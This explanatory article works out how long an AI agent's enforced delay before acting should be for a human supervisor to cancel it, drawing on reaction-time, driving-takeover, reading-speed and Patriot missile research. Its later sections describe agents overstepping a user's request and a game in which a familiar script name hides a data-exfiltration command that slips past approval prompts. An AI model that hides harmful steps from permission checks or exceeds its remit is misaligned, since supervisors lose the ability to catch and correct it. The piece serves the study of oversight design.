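# How Long to Delay an AI Agent's Action So That a Person Can Cancel It

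## What an enforced delay is and what it must leave time for

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act for a person or an organisation, such as by sending messages, changing files, placing orders or running code. Some agents announce an action, wait for a fixed time, and then take it unless somebody cancels. The wait is meant to give people time to cancel, so its length should depend on how quickly they respond and whether they respond at all.

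Suppose a small company has an agent that handles its correspondence. A notice appears in the office chat that in 30 seconds the agent will email the customer list to an address outside the company. The notice has a cancel button next to it. The agent has mixed up two people with similar names, and the address belongs to a contractor who has no right to the list.

The office manager can stop the email only if several steps finish before it leaves. The alert has to get from the agent's server to her screen, and she has to notice it while working on a spreadsheet. She then has to read it and work out which list the agent means and who the recipient is, which might mean searching her own mail. She also has to decide that the email is a mistake and that no colleague asked for it that morning. Finally, her click to cancel has to reach the mail software. If the delay is 30 seconds and these steps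 take 31, the list has already gone to a stranger, and nobody can retrieve it from their inbox.

Those 30 seconds are an *enforced delay*, a pause that the surrounding system imposes between the announcement of an action and its execution. The system must impose the pause because an agent that merely intends to wait might fail to. The *cancellation window* is the time during the delay in which a person can still stop the action. The *supervisor*, here the office manager, is whoever has both the authority and the means to cancel. A trainee who sees the same message but has no cancel button is not a supervisor.

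### What silence does

The familiar alternative is an *approval prompt*, which holds the action until a person says yes. The two can look nearly identical on a screen, but they differ when the person doesn't respond. If the manager is at lunch, an approval prompt holds up the list and any other work that depends on her answer until she comes back. With an enforced delay, the list goes out after 30 seconds.

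Miller (2005) made the same distinction in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force on how people delegate tasks to machines. Under "approval" authority, a subordinate cannot proceed until the supervisor has accepted a plan. Under "override" authority, the subordinate proceeds unless the supervisor intervenes, perhaps after an agreed delay. Miller warned that under override, the supervisor may not be able to intervene in time, and that a late intervention may itself disrupt the system. Miller also allowed the authority to differ between tasks in the same job, so a drone might need approval to take off but not to choose its route. An office agent could likewise delay routine replies by 30 seconds and ask for approval before sending anything with the customer list attached.

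Aviation has names for both arrangements. Under *management by consent*, the automation stops before each important step until the pilot agrees to it. Under *management by exception*, it carries on unless the pilot objects. The Airbus A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it, while flight computers in general would fly a whole stored route unless somebody changed the instructions. An enforced delay is a form of management by exception that gives the person a set time to object. Both arrangements have known weaknesses, since pilots who must consent can start agreeing by reflex, and those who need only object can lose track of the flight.

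### Level 6

The idea of an enforced delay is decades older than AI agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels for dividing work between a person and a computer. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprinted the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is an approval prompt. At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", which is an enforced delay. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the person learns of it afterwards or possibly never.

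For Inagaki, the supervisor keeps final authority up to level 5 and loses it from level 6 on. At level 6 she can still veto the computer's choice, but only for a limited time, after which the choice stands even if she disagrees.

Inagaki's example of level 6 in service is an automatic system that keeps combat aircraft from hitting the ground. The computer warns the pilot to pull up. A pilot who pulls up hard keeps control, but if the pilot does nothing, the computer takes over and flies the escape manoeuvre. A pilot who has blacked out or is looking the wrong way needs the computer to act. The office agent also acts if its supervisor does nothing, but its action may cause harm, so an absent supervisor is the worst case. A good record for level 6 in the cockpit is therefore little evidence that it suits an agent with access to a customer list.

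Speed is the main reason to accept the arrangement anyway. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated part of an emergency procedure for a nuclear reactor with a ruptured steam-generator tube, and compared levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the sequence of tasks. Level 7 was best for the operator's mental workload, presumably because a person who holds a veto still has to monitor what the system is doing.

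*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that people struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed, and that rolling back may be impossible once an agent has done something irreversible. An enforced delay addresses both problems fairly directly, because it slows one chosen step to a pace a person can follow before any damage is done.

### Where the seconds go

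The supervisor's *response time* runs from when the window opens until her cancellation takes effect. It has five stages, which this table adds up for the office manager using invented times in seconds.

| Stage | It ends when | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches her | the message is on her screen | 2 |
| She notices | her attention has moved to the message | 9 |
| She understands | she knows what the agent will do, and to whom | 11 |
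| She decides | she has settled on cancelling | 3 |
| The cancellation takes effect | the email can no longer leave | 2 |

The total is 27 seconds. The *time margin*, which is the time available minus the time she should need, is therefore 3 seconds, and checking the address book once would use it up.

An enforced delay must leave time for the person to react as well as to click cancel. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* concerns much larger dangers, but its comparison with driving applies here. A car's stopping distance includes the distance it covers while the driver is reacting, so even perfect brakes are no use to a driver with no time to react. Likewise, a cancel button that works instantly doesn't help if the agent acts before the person can react.

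People can sometimes go through the stages very fast. When an engine fails during take-off, according to Inagaki, the pilots have only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. But they are already watching, and they have prepared for this one decision and have a rule for it, which is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and otherwise keep going. Inagaki stresses that the decision is hard even so. The office manager, by contrast, was thinking about a spreadsheet and has no comparable rule for customer lists.

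The first stage can also be slow on purpose, because some alarms do more harm than good at the wrong moment. Inagaki describes cockpits in which the engine fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to, for example, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1 (the takeoff decision speed). A chat program set to "do not disturb" also holds back alerts, but the agent's delay keeps counting down in the meantime.

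Office computing has a model of its own. Burgess (2000), in *On the theory of system administration*, compared automatic repair of computer faults with alarms that call a human administrator, and wrote the human response time as a sum with a floor and no ceiling:

∞ ≥ t ≥ T_w + T_d + T_e

T_d is the time to decide on the right response and T_e the time to carry it out. Burgess put each at "seconds to minutes". T_w is the time the person is busy or unavailable, and it can be much longer than the other two. To allow for eight hours of sleep, Burgess gave it a lower bound that varies between zero and eight hours. (The printed formula, 4(1 + sin(t/24)) with t in hours, is clearly meant to repeat daily but lacks the 2π needed to do so.) These are rules of thumb, and Burgess reported no measurements to support them. The model also concerns an administrator who applies a policy settled in advance,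 so it has no separate term for working out what is going on. A supervisor would also need time for that when an agent's action is unfamiliar.

The infinity sign is the most useful part because it means that response times have no upper limit. They do have a lower limit, since nobody can read a message in zero seconds.

### Why the average misleads

A quantity with a floor and no ceiling tends to have a *skewed* distribution: most of the values bunch together at the low end and a few lie very far out. Take ten response times, in seconds, again made up:

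8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 16, 19, 25, 240, 1,500

The supervisor was at her desk for eight of the ten responses, on the phone for one, and out getting a sandwich for the other. Her average response time was about 185 seconds, but none of the ten was close to that. Setting the delay to the average would slow the agent without catching more actions, since a 185-second window catches the same eight as a 30-second window and holds up the agent's work for an extra two and a half minutes.

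The opposite mistake is to throw out the two slow responses as flukes. The other eight average just over 14 seconds, and a window of that length would have left time to cancel five of the ten actions.

The better tool is the *percentile*, the value below which a given share of the measurements falls. The 80th percentile of this set is between 25 and 240 seconds, because eight of the ten responses took 25 seconds or less. To include nine of the ten, the window has to be longer than 240 seconds. Ten measurements are too few to locate the 95th percentile, because the estimate would depend on a single slow response. This makes it hard to set a delay, since the slow responses matter most and a small sample contains hardly any of them.

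Percentiles of response time describe only the occasions when the supervisor tried to cancel. A company wants to know the *catch rate*, the share of harmful actions that she cancels before the agent carries them out. That rate also depends on how often she doesn't try.

### Three ways to fail

Suppose the agent announced 20 harmful actions that month. The ten response times above come from the ten actions that the supervisor tried to cancel. She read six more, thought they were harmless, and let them through. The agent announced the other four at night, when nobody was on duty.

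With a 30-second window, the catch rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. A window longer than 25 minutes would catch two more actions and raise the rate to 50%, but extending it further would not raise the rate again. Whether a longer window is practical depends on the action. An email to a contractor can usually wait that long. Inagaki mentions that the Aegis ship-defence system has a fully automated mode because an operator may be unable to finish the necessary steps before a response is due.

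More time would have done little to help the supervisor catch the six actions that looked harmless. She had the announcement in front of her but did not recognise the problem, perhaps because the message named a file and an address and nothing in it looked odd. Gardhouse and colleagues raise a similar objection to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to intervene or press a stop button. They argue that the article assumes an agent's behaviour can be made understandable to a person in real time. Its wording can be largely satisfied by giving a supervisor a working stop button, even if she cannot tell when to press it.

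The remaining four happened at night, when a delay of seconds or minutes would not have reached anyone. A delay would have helped only if it had lasted until morning, or if the system had done something other than go ahead when no one answered.

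## How fast a person who is watching can react

An enforced delay is most likely to work when the supervisor is already looking at the screen as the notice appears. Her response time sets a lower limit on the delay, since a delay too short for her will also be too short for someone who isn't watching. Psychologists have timed such responses since the nineteenth century. More recently, researchers have timed how long people need to take over from a self-driving car, which is closer to cancelling an agent's action.

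### Reaction times and their long tail

In a *simple reaction* test, which has one signal and one response, a healthy young adult takes about 0.2 to 0.25 seconds to press a key when a light comes on. A *choice reaction* test has several signals, each with its own response. Reacting usually takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds with two options, and each doubling of the options adds a roughly constant amount of time (Hick's law). These are textbook values for alert people who know that a signal is coming. A supervisor deciding whether to cancel an action also faces a choice, but her signal is much harder to read than a light.

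Reaction times are skewed like the ten invented response times above, with a long tail of slow ones. A common description of this shape is the *ex-Gaussian* distribution, which treats each reaction time as the sum of two random parts. One comes from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so μ roughly locates the quick responses and σ measures their spread. The other comes from an exponential distribution with mean τ, in which small values are common and large ones are increasingly rare. A larger τ means a longer tail. Some psychologists interpret τ as lapses of attention, but the curve can fit well even if they are wrong.

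The mean of the whole distribution is μ + τ and its variance is σ² + τ². For an easy choice test, plausible values are μ = 400, σ = 40 and τ = 100 milliseconds, which give a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 108. The table compares this curve with an ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Share of responses finished | Ex-Gaussian (ms) | Bell curve (ms) |
|---|---|---|
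| 50% | 476 | 500 |
| 95% | 708 | 677 |
| 99% | 869 | 751 |
| 99.9% | 1,099 | 833 |

Assuming a bell curve gives nearly the right time for the typical response, but is off by a quarter of a second for the slowest one in a thousand. That error hardly matters when setting an agent's delay. But responses that take whole seconds are skewed too, and for those the same assumption leads to an error of seconds.

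### What a glance is enough for

A road hazard is harder to recognise than a light. In an experiment that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in 2019, Benjamin Wolfe and colleagues showed 49 people snippets of dashcam video. About half the videos contained a hazard, such as a moose walking into the road. After each snippet, they pressed a brake pedal if they had seen a hazard and an accelerator if they hadn't. A wrong answer made the next snippet slightly longer and a right answer made it shorter, so the length settled around what each person needed to tell whether there was a hazard.

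People aged 20 to 25 needed 220 milliseconds of video to detect a hazard, and people aged 55 to 69 needed 403. In a second test they had to choose which way to steer around it, and the times rose to 388 and 605 milliseconds.

These figures measure how much the participants had to see. They aren't reaction times, because they leave out the time to look up from a phone or turn a wheel. They also don't mark the point at which mistakes stop, because the procedure kept shortening the video until people made mistakes again. According to the same account, other studies found that drivers already watching the road take about 1.5 seconds to physically avoid a hazard.

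Even so, people can evidently grasp a scene very quickly when it is familiar. Few supervisors are as familiar with database changes as drivers are with roads, so they may take longer to understand what they see.

### When a car hands back control

*Takeover time* is the time a person needs to resume control from an automated system after being asked to. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which reported 520 average takeover times from 4,556 people. Nearly all of the studies used driving simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

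Reaction times vary widely with the situation, as two experiments from near the ends of that range show. People who had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. Drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took an average of 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. The countdown is probably the closest thing in these studies to an agent's cancellation window.

The drivers with the countdown could presumably have moved sooner, but they had no reason to hurry. When experimenters varied only the time available, drivers with more of it took 1.35 seconds longer on average. In an earlier tally of 25 studies, drivers also took longer when they had more time: an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds, 2.05 when they had 4, 2.69 when they had 6, and 3.04 when they had 7. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to act quickly from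 the motivation to do so. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat first.

This makes it harder to choose a delay by experiment. If a company tries a two-minute window and its supervisors take 40 seconds to cancel, it cannot conclude that they need 40 seconds. It also can't assume that doubling the window will double the spare time, because people will use some of the extra time to check things, which is often worthwhile.

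The way an agent announces an action may also affect how fast a person reacts. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request to take over, although only a handful of studies made that comparison. Holding a phone or tablet slowed them by 1.33 seconds. They were also 1 second slower the first time they had to take over than the next time. Laboratory averages may therefore be too low for a supervisor, because most experiments tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a supervisor may go months between harmful actions.

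The averages also need converting into percentiles before they say much about a delay. Zhang and colleagues found that a *lognormal* curve, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, fitted their 520 averages better than an ordinary bell curve did. Suppose that individual takeover times are lognormal as well. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was 1.123 times the median. For a lognormal curve that ratio equals e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms, so s is about 0.48. A mean of 2.72 seconds then implies:

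- a median of 2.4 seconds
- a 95th percentile of 5.3 seconds
- a 99th percentile of 7.4 seconds

This rough estimate is optimistic because the published averages leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to propose a generally safe amount of time, since accidents come from the extreme cases.

Take-over times vary even more when there is no emergency. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control with no time pressure, after either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. The newspaper readers were slower and varied more. Claims Journal (2017), an insurance publication, gives the range of take-over times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

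In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculated an average reaction time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers had recorded on the road. This is less than half the figure from the mostly simulated studies, most likely because many of the people in the cars were test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble.

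### How much time researchers recommend

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find how much time a car should give its driver to take over and deal with the situation. Recommendations from the experiments they tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the takeover times leaves an average of 6 seconds for the driver to settle in and deal with the situation, on top of 2.65 seconds to take over. They therefore suggest that this extra time should be two to three times the takeover time.

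In eight of the eleven experiments, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest time tested, so the results can't show that it is enough. Comparing 4 seconds with 7, for example, can show only that 7 is better.

Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which results improve as drivers get more time than they need and then get worse when the time becomes excessive, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Their review describes this pattern only qualitatively and doesn't specify when results start to get worse. In one experiment that tried times from 3 to 60 seconds, the researchers settled on 10 seconds as an acceptable compromise between safety and efficiency. In another, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

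### Hands on the wheel

Researchers usually measure a driver's takeover time up to the moment the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. A driver can do either without understanding what is happening.

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, put 89 drivers in a simulator and had them type messages or search the internet while the car drove itself. Then a broken-down vehicle appeared ahead, leaving 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before a collision. The researchers sorted the drivers by how they had divided their attention before the vehicle appeared. Drivers in the worst group had at some point gone an average of 44 seconds without looking at the road.

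That group was as quick as the others to look up (about 0.7 seconds) and to touch the wheel (about 1.1 seconds). But they took 2.31 seconds to start braking, compared with 1.63 for the drivers who had glanced up most often. Of the least watchful drivers, 45% crashed, compared with 15% of the most watchful. The delay seems to have come from working out the situation, since the physical movements took everyone about the same time.

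In a second experiment, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues gave 79 drivers a less dangerous problem. Some drivers wrote an email, read the news or watched a video, while a control group of 11 had no other task. The car lost the lane markings in a bend and gave them 4 seconds to take over before the automated driving switched off. A gust of wind hit the car as soon as the driver had control.

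All four groups took about 1.5 seconds to get their hands back on the wheel. The screen was fixed to the console, so nobody had to put down a phone. Over the next ten seconds, the control group strayed an average of 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane, the news readers 28 and the video watchers 29. The differences and the groups were both small, but the findings fit the earlier result. Distraction had little effect on how quickly drivers grabbed the wheel, but more on how they drove afterwards.

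In the same experiment, 36.6% of all drivers let the 4 seconds run out without doing anything, a result that may matter more for agents. The share was almost the same among drivers with no distraction, and 56.3% among those watching a video. Zeeb and colleagues suggest that many drivers saw no urgency. In the simulator, drivers who waited were given control of the car anyway, but a supervisor who waited would let the agent's action go ahead.

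Drivers take longer to rebuild a picture of the traffic than to reach the wheel. Researchers call that picture *situation awareness*: knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) put the time at about 7 seconds for drivers who had been looking elsewhere. In an older simulator experiment cited by Zeeb and colleagues, distracted drivers given 6 to 8 seconds handled the situation as well as people who had been driving all along. But another team found that drivers given 7 seconds still understood the situation poorly.

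### Sharing the job with a machine

Companies may also use an automatic filter to block most harmful actions before they reach the supervisor, which could make her slower to stop the rest. Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues (2025), in *Shared control impairs cognitive control*, studied *response inhibition*, the ability to hold back an action that has become inappropriate. Psychologists normally test this ability in people who must do all the stopping themselves. In this experiment, participants shared the job with an AI that often stopped for them but sometimes didn't.

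Sharing control with the AI significantly slowed the participants' own stopping, even when the AI did not intervene and they were the only remaining safeguard.

The comparison with cancelling is imperfect because the participants were holding back their own movements, which takes a fraction of a second, while a supervisor stops something a program is about to do. The result is still a reason to measure response times with the filter on, since times measured without it may be too short. But a filter that blocks most harmful actions could easily be worth a slower response to the few it misses.

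### Five seconds before a lethal engagement

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, has tried to turn evidence like this into law. In 2026, ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposed requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells. It cites driving studies for the lower limit, combat studies for the upper limit, and the friendly aircraft that American Patriot missiles shot down in 2003.

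From the driving studies, ARI concludes that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, that their understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds, and that further time adds little. ARI's figure of 5 seconds is the midpoint. The 3-second minimum is plausible, since the average driver has barely taken over by then. But if understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds, then 7 is a better choice than 5 when the person needs to make a considered judgement. ARI's figure matches the shortest of the recommendations that Liang and colleagues collected.

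The upper limit rests on research in which soldiers became worse at telling friend from foe when position updates arrived about 10 seconds late. ARI treats this as a sign that waiting is harmful, but those soldiers had old information. An operator who waits 10 seconds in front of a live display has current information and more time to consider it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such a wait is harmful, though there may well be good military reasons to avoid it, such as an enemy who shoots first.

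The Patriot case is the most instructive, partly because ARI's account of it counts against the proposal. ARI says the operator who shot down a British Tornado jet had less than ten seconds between detecting the target and the missile hitting it. It says this wasn't enough time for a trained operator to override the recommendation, and concedes that "a five-second floor doesn't fix that problem", though it might make a fix possible.

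The ten seconds also include the missile's flight, which the proposed five do not. If the operator could have used nearly all ten seconds to decide, five would have been even less adequate. If the flight took up most of them, the case doesn't show how long the operator had to decide, so it can't support any particular number.

John Hawley, a psychologist who investigated the shootdowns for the US Army, puts most of the blame on the crews' training. Patriot units made 11 engagements in that campaign, and two of them hit friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier tests had exposed such errors, but the information never reached the crews' training. Their units taught them to react quickly and trust the system without question.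 An Army inquiry concluded that the weapon was too lethal for crews with so little training, which is hard to reconcile with ARI's "trained operator". Five more seconds would have helped those crews only if they had known that the classification could be wrong and how to check it.

The second shootdown happened after commanders had added a pause. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the Patriot system has an automatic mode in which it fires unless an operator stops it, just as an agent with an enforced delay acts unless a person cancels. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the units were in automatic mode, the first available launcher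 fired, and its missile shot down a US Navy F-18.

The standby had no time limit, so it put no time pressure on the officer. He apparently didn't know, or had forgotten, that ending it would fire a missile. A five-second delay at that point might have saved the aircraft if the screen had also shown that a missile was about to launch and somebody had been ready to stop it.

ARI's five seconds is therefore best understood as a guard against reviews too short to be meaningful. ARI calls it a minimum, and would allow longer waits where an attack is harder to reverse or civilians are nearby. Five seconds is too low an estimate of how long a person needs to judge a machine's recommendation, even by the driving studies it is based on.

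### From the steering wheel to the cancel button

Some of these findings should apply fairly well to software. Some of a supervisor's responses will be much slower than most, and supervisors will probably take longer when given more time. They should notice a sound sooner than a silent banner. They can also have a hand on the mouse well before they understand the notice, so a quick click doesn't prove they thought about it.

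Cancelling is easier than taking over a car in that the supervisor has nothing to control afterwards. A driver who has taken over still has to drive, and a hasty swerve can cause the crash it was meant to avoid. The supervisor may therefore not need the 6 seconds that Liang and colleagues found on top of the takeover time. If a mistaken cancellation wastes only a few minutes, she can also stop the action first and investigate later. She can then use a rule similar to the pilots' rule for aborting a take-off, such as cancelling any email to an outside address that she doesn't recognise. This turns a difficult judgement back into something closer to a choice reaction. Such a rule works less well when stopping does damage, as it could halfway through moving a database.

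The supervisor's task is harder in other respects. She has to read a description of something that hasn't happened yet, often written by the agent, and that takes much longer than looking up and seeing a broken-down vehicle on the road, as the driver does.

The takeover figures suggest that 5 to 8 seconds would be enough for most first responses from a supervisor who is watching, knows this kind of action and has a rule for it. A supervisor who is at her desk but looking at something else may need about 7 seconds just to catch up on what is happening. Neither figure includes the time needed to read an unfamiliar notice. The office manager spent 11 of her 27 seconds working out what the agent was about to send, and to whom.

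## How long it takes to understand a proposed action

The office manager needed those 11 seconds for a one-sentence notice about work she knows well. Many actions take longer to understand, and even an alert supervisor needs at least enough time to read the notice.

### Reading time

Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies of 18,573 people. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. At the average speed, a person can read about 20 words in five seconds. Older adults and people reading in a second language need longer.

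Those speeds are for following a text, and checking one is probably slower. Brysbaert describes a test in which students read paragraphs of about 52 words and ticked off a word near the end that didn't belong. Students tested in 1928 averaged 154 words a minute, and those tested in 1978 averaged 130. The paragraphs were fairly difficult, so looking for the odd word may explain only part of the slowness. But a supervisor is also looking for something that doesn't belong, so 130 words a minute is a sensible cautious figure.

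| What she has to read | Words | At 238 words a minute | At 130 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short notice | 20 | 5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| A shell command with its context | 30 | 8 seconds | 14 seconds |
| A short email | 120 | 30 seconds | 55 seconds |

A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer. Its context here is the agent's one-line explanation and the script that the command runs. Both times are probably too short for the command, because code is full of symbols and abbreviations. Reading the short email would take the manager's whole 30-second delay and leave her no time to decide whether to cancel it.

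Code changes take much longer to understand. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends that reviewers cover fewer than 500 lines an hour and look at about 200 lines at a time, because they find a smaller share of the defects when they review more code at once. At that pace, a 200-line change takes at least 24 minutes. A short delay is enough for a supervisor who only wants to know whether the agent has touched the payment system, since checking the list of changed files takes a few seconds. If the company wants somebody to review the code itself, it needs an approval prompt or a delay of at least half an hour.

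The manager could go faster by scanning the email for a particular word instead of reading it. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have several reading speeds to choose from, apart from this difference between scanning and reading. An earlier researcher, Carver, put scanning at about 650 words a minute, which would get her through the email in 11 seconds. She could scan if she had a rule such as "cancel any email that contains a bank account number", but she would miss whatever the rule didn't cover.

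### How long people take when nobody hurries them

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recorded how long people spent deciding about an agent's actions. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were part of the user's request and 7 went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

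One group had to allow or deny every action. The descriptions were short ("Permanently delete an old work timesheet"), and each takes 1 to 3 seconds to read at average speed. Participants spent 142 seconds on the 18 actions, or about 8 seconds per action. They spent some of the extra time on details such as the recipient or the amount, and presumably spent the rest deciding.

In a second group, an AI model let 8 actions through and left people to decide the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. Those participants spent 120 seconds in total, or 12 seconds per decision. They were slower most likely because the model had removed the easy cases. A company that filters out routine actions should therefore expect its supervisors to take longer on each remaining one, in addition to any slowing from sharing the job with a machine.

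People chose to spend an average of 8 seconds on each decision, which wasn't long enough to make them reliable. The first group approved 40% of the actions that went too far. Nearly everybody approved one of these, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users might welcome. Without that action, the figure is still 32%. Because 8 seconds is an average, a window of that length would cut off a good share of the decisions.

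### What a deadline does to judgement

People make more mistakes when they decide faster. The usual explanation is that they collect evidence for each answer until they have enough to choose, and a deadline forces them to choose with less evidence.

Psychologists use a number called *d′* ("d-prime") to measure how well a person can tell two kinds of thing apart. Suppose the supervisor's impression of danger varies from case to case, following one bell curve for harmful actions and another for harmless ones. Then d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, she is guessing. If she doesn't favour either answer, the share of cases she gets right is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This is 69% for a d′ of 1 and 84% for a d′ of 2.

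In the simplest model, each moment of study adds an independent piece of evidence of the same quality, so d′ grows with the square root of time. Somebody who is right 69% of the time after 4 seconds would be right 84% of the time after 16 seconds and 98% after 64. Real people's accuracy levels off sooner because they run out of new things to look at, and more time doesn't help if the decisive fact isn't on the screen.

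*Matching Faces Against the Clock* tested the trade-off with time limits about as long as a short cancellation window. Participants matched faces while a display showed them how many were left and whether they were on schedule. The time allowed for each decision either fell from 10 seconds to 2 or rose from 2 to 10. Using both orders was a good precaution because people tire over a session, and if the time had only fallen, the effects of tiredness would have looked the same as those of time pressure.

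In the first experiment, sensitivity (d′) was lower at 4 and 2 seconds than at 8 when the time allowed decreased, and lower at 2 seconds than at 4 or 10 when it increased. In the second, it was lower at 1 second than at 2 or 4. Time pressure harmed people's judgement, but the researchers couldn't identify a cutoff below which judgement consistently got worse.

As the time limit fell from 10 seconds to 4, people took about as long over each decision as before, but they were doing worse by the end. Feeling hurried may have been enough to distract them. They may also have been tired, since the drop at 4 seconds didn't appear when the limits came in the reverse order. Either way, a company should test a visible countdown on its supervisors before relying on one.

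Judging messages is closer to a supervisor's work than matching faces is. In *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, people sorted fraudulent material from legitimate material. Those under time pressure had a d′ of 1.70, against 2.49 for the rest. Each figure appears to be a total over two kinds of fraud, because the averages for the two kinds, 0.88 and 1.22, add up to the midpoint between the groups. If so, accuracy averaged about 66% with time pressure and 73% without. This loss is modest, and people within each group differed from one another by much more.

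### A game against the clock

In 2026 a software developer published a browser game in which the player supervises a coding agent. According to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the player has 60 seconds to approve or deny as many commands as possible. Some commands are routine, but others would wipe the player's files or send passwords to a stranger.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that, over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player approved about a third of the threats. Players did best with obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, missing 11.7% of them. They missed 35% of the commands that tried to access something outside the project, such as a file of cloud passwords.

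Players also denied many harmless commands. For example, 45% blocked one that looked alarming but only deleted old build files, a routine task for programmers. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

The command that fooled the most players was `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. npm is a tool for JavaScript projects, and this command runs whatever is listed under "analyze" in a file called package.json. In the game, that entry ran an ordinary report on the program's size and also sent the results to an outside server. The command would have looked the same if the entry had been harmless.

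Someone had to put the dangerous content in the file before the command ran. An agent may be able to edit such a file without asking, and then request permission for a command that the developer has run many times. A cancellation window on the command alone comes after the edit that made it dangerous, so the developer could catch the problem only by knowing the file's current contents.

Players did have that information in the agent's log, which showed the full entry just above the prompt. But the explanation, entry and command together come to about 30 words and fragments of code, which take about 8 seconds to read at the speed for ordinary prose. Players made about 10 decisions in a 60-second run, an average of 6 seconds each, including the pauses the game imposed after mistakes. Many probably read the command and skipped the log.

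Two other commands in the game also hid their threat behind a script name. Players missed these three commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

How much can a game like this show? The players chose to take part, many of them after seeing it on a forum for programmers. They had nothing to lose, and some were clearly fooling around, since 7% approved every command. One person could play many times, so 40,000 runs aren't 40,000 people. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than a supervisor would meet at work. The miss rate of one third is therefore no guide to what happens in an office, where the true figure could be lower because people have more time or higher because they aren't expecting trouble. (Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, which the post also cites, found a miss rate of 86.4%.)

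Comparisons between commands are more reliable, because the players faced them in the same game under the same time pressure. The most useful result is probably that a familiar script name nearly doubled the miss rate, although the commands differed in other ways too.

The same problem occurs outside the game. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 31 of the 290 reports it examined, an approval prompt had given the user too little information. Its example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs any code the script contains. Developers may also be less careful with commands than with code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

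### When an action becomes recognisably wrong

So far the harmful action has been one that a careful reader could identify. With many actions, careful readers disagree.

In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three trained annotators a record of 56 actions by a coding agent that was trying to fix a bug in astronomy software. Each annotator used the same written instructions to mark the actions at which somebody should step in. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was on all three lists, and only six were on two.

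If the three annotators had marked the same numbers of actions at random, we would expect about four actions to be on at least two lists, so they agreed only slightly more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, the standard measure of agreement, was 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.667.

The study used a single record, in which the agent eventually fixed the bug. The annotators were mostly looking for signs that the agent was stuck or confused, which is a vaguer fault than emailing the wrong person. They would probably have agreed at once if it had tried to delete a customer database. But the study suggests that in an agent's ordinary work, there may be no single moment when a supervisor should react.

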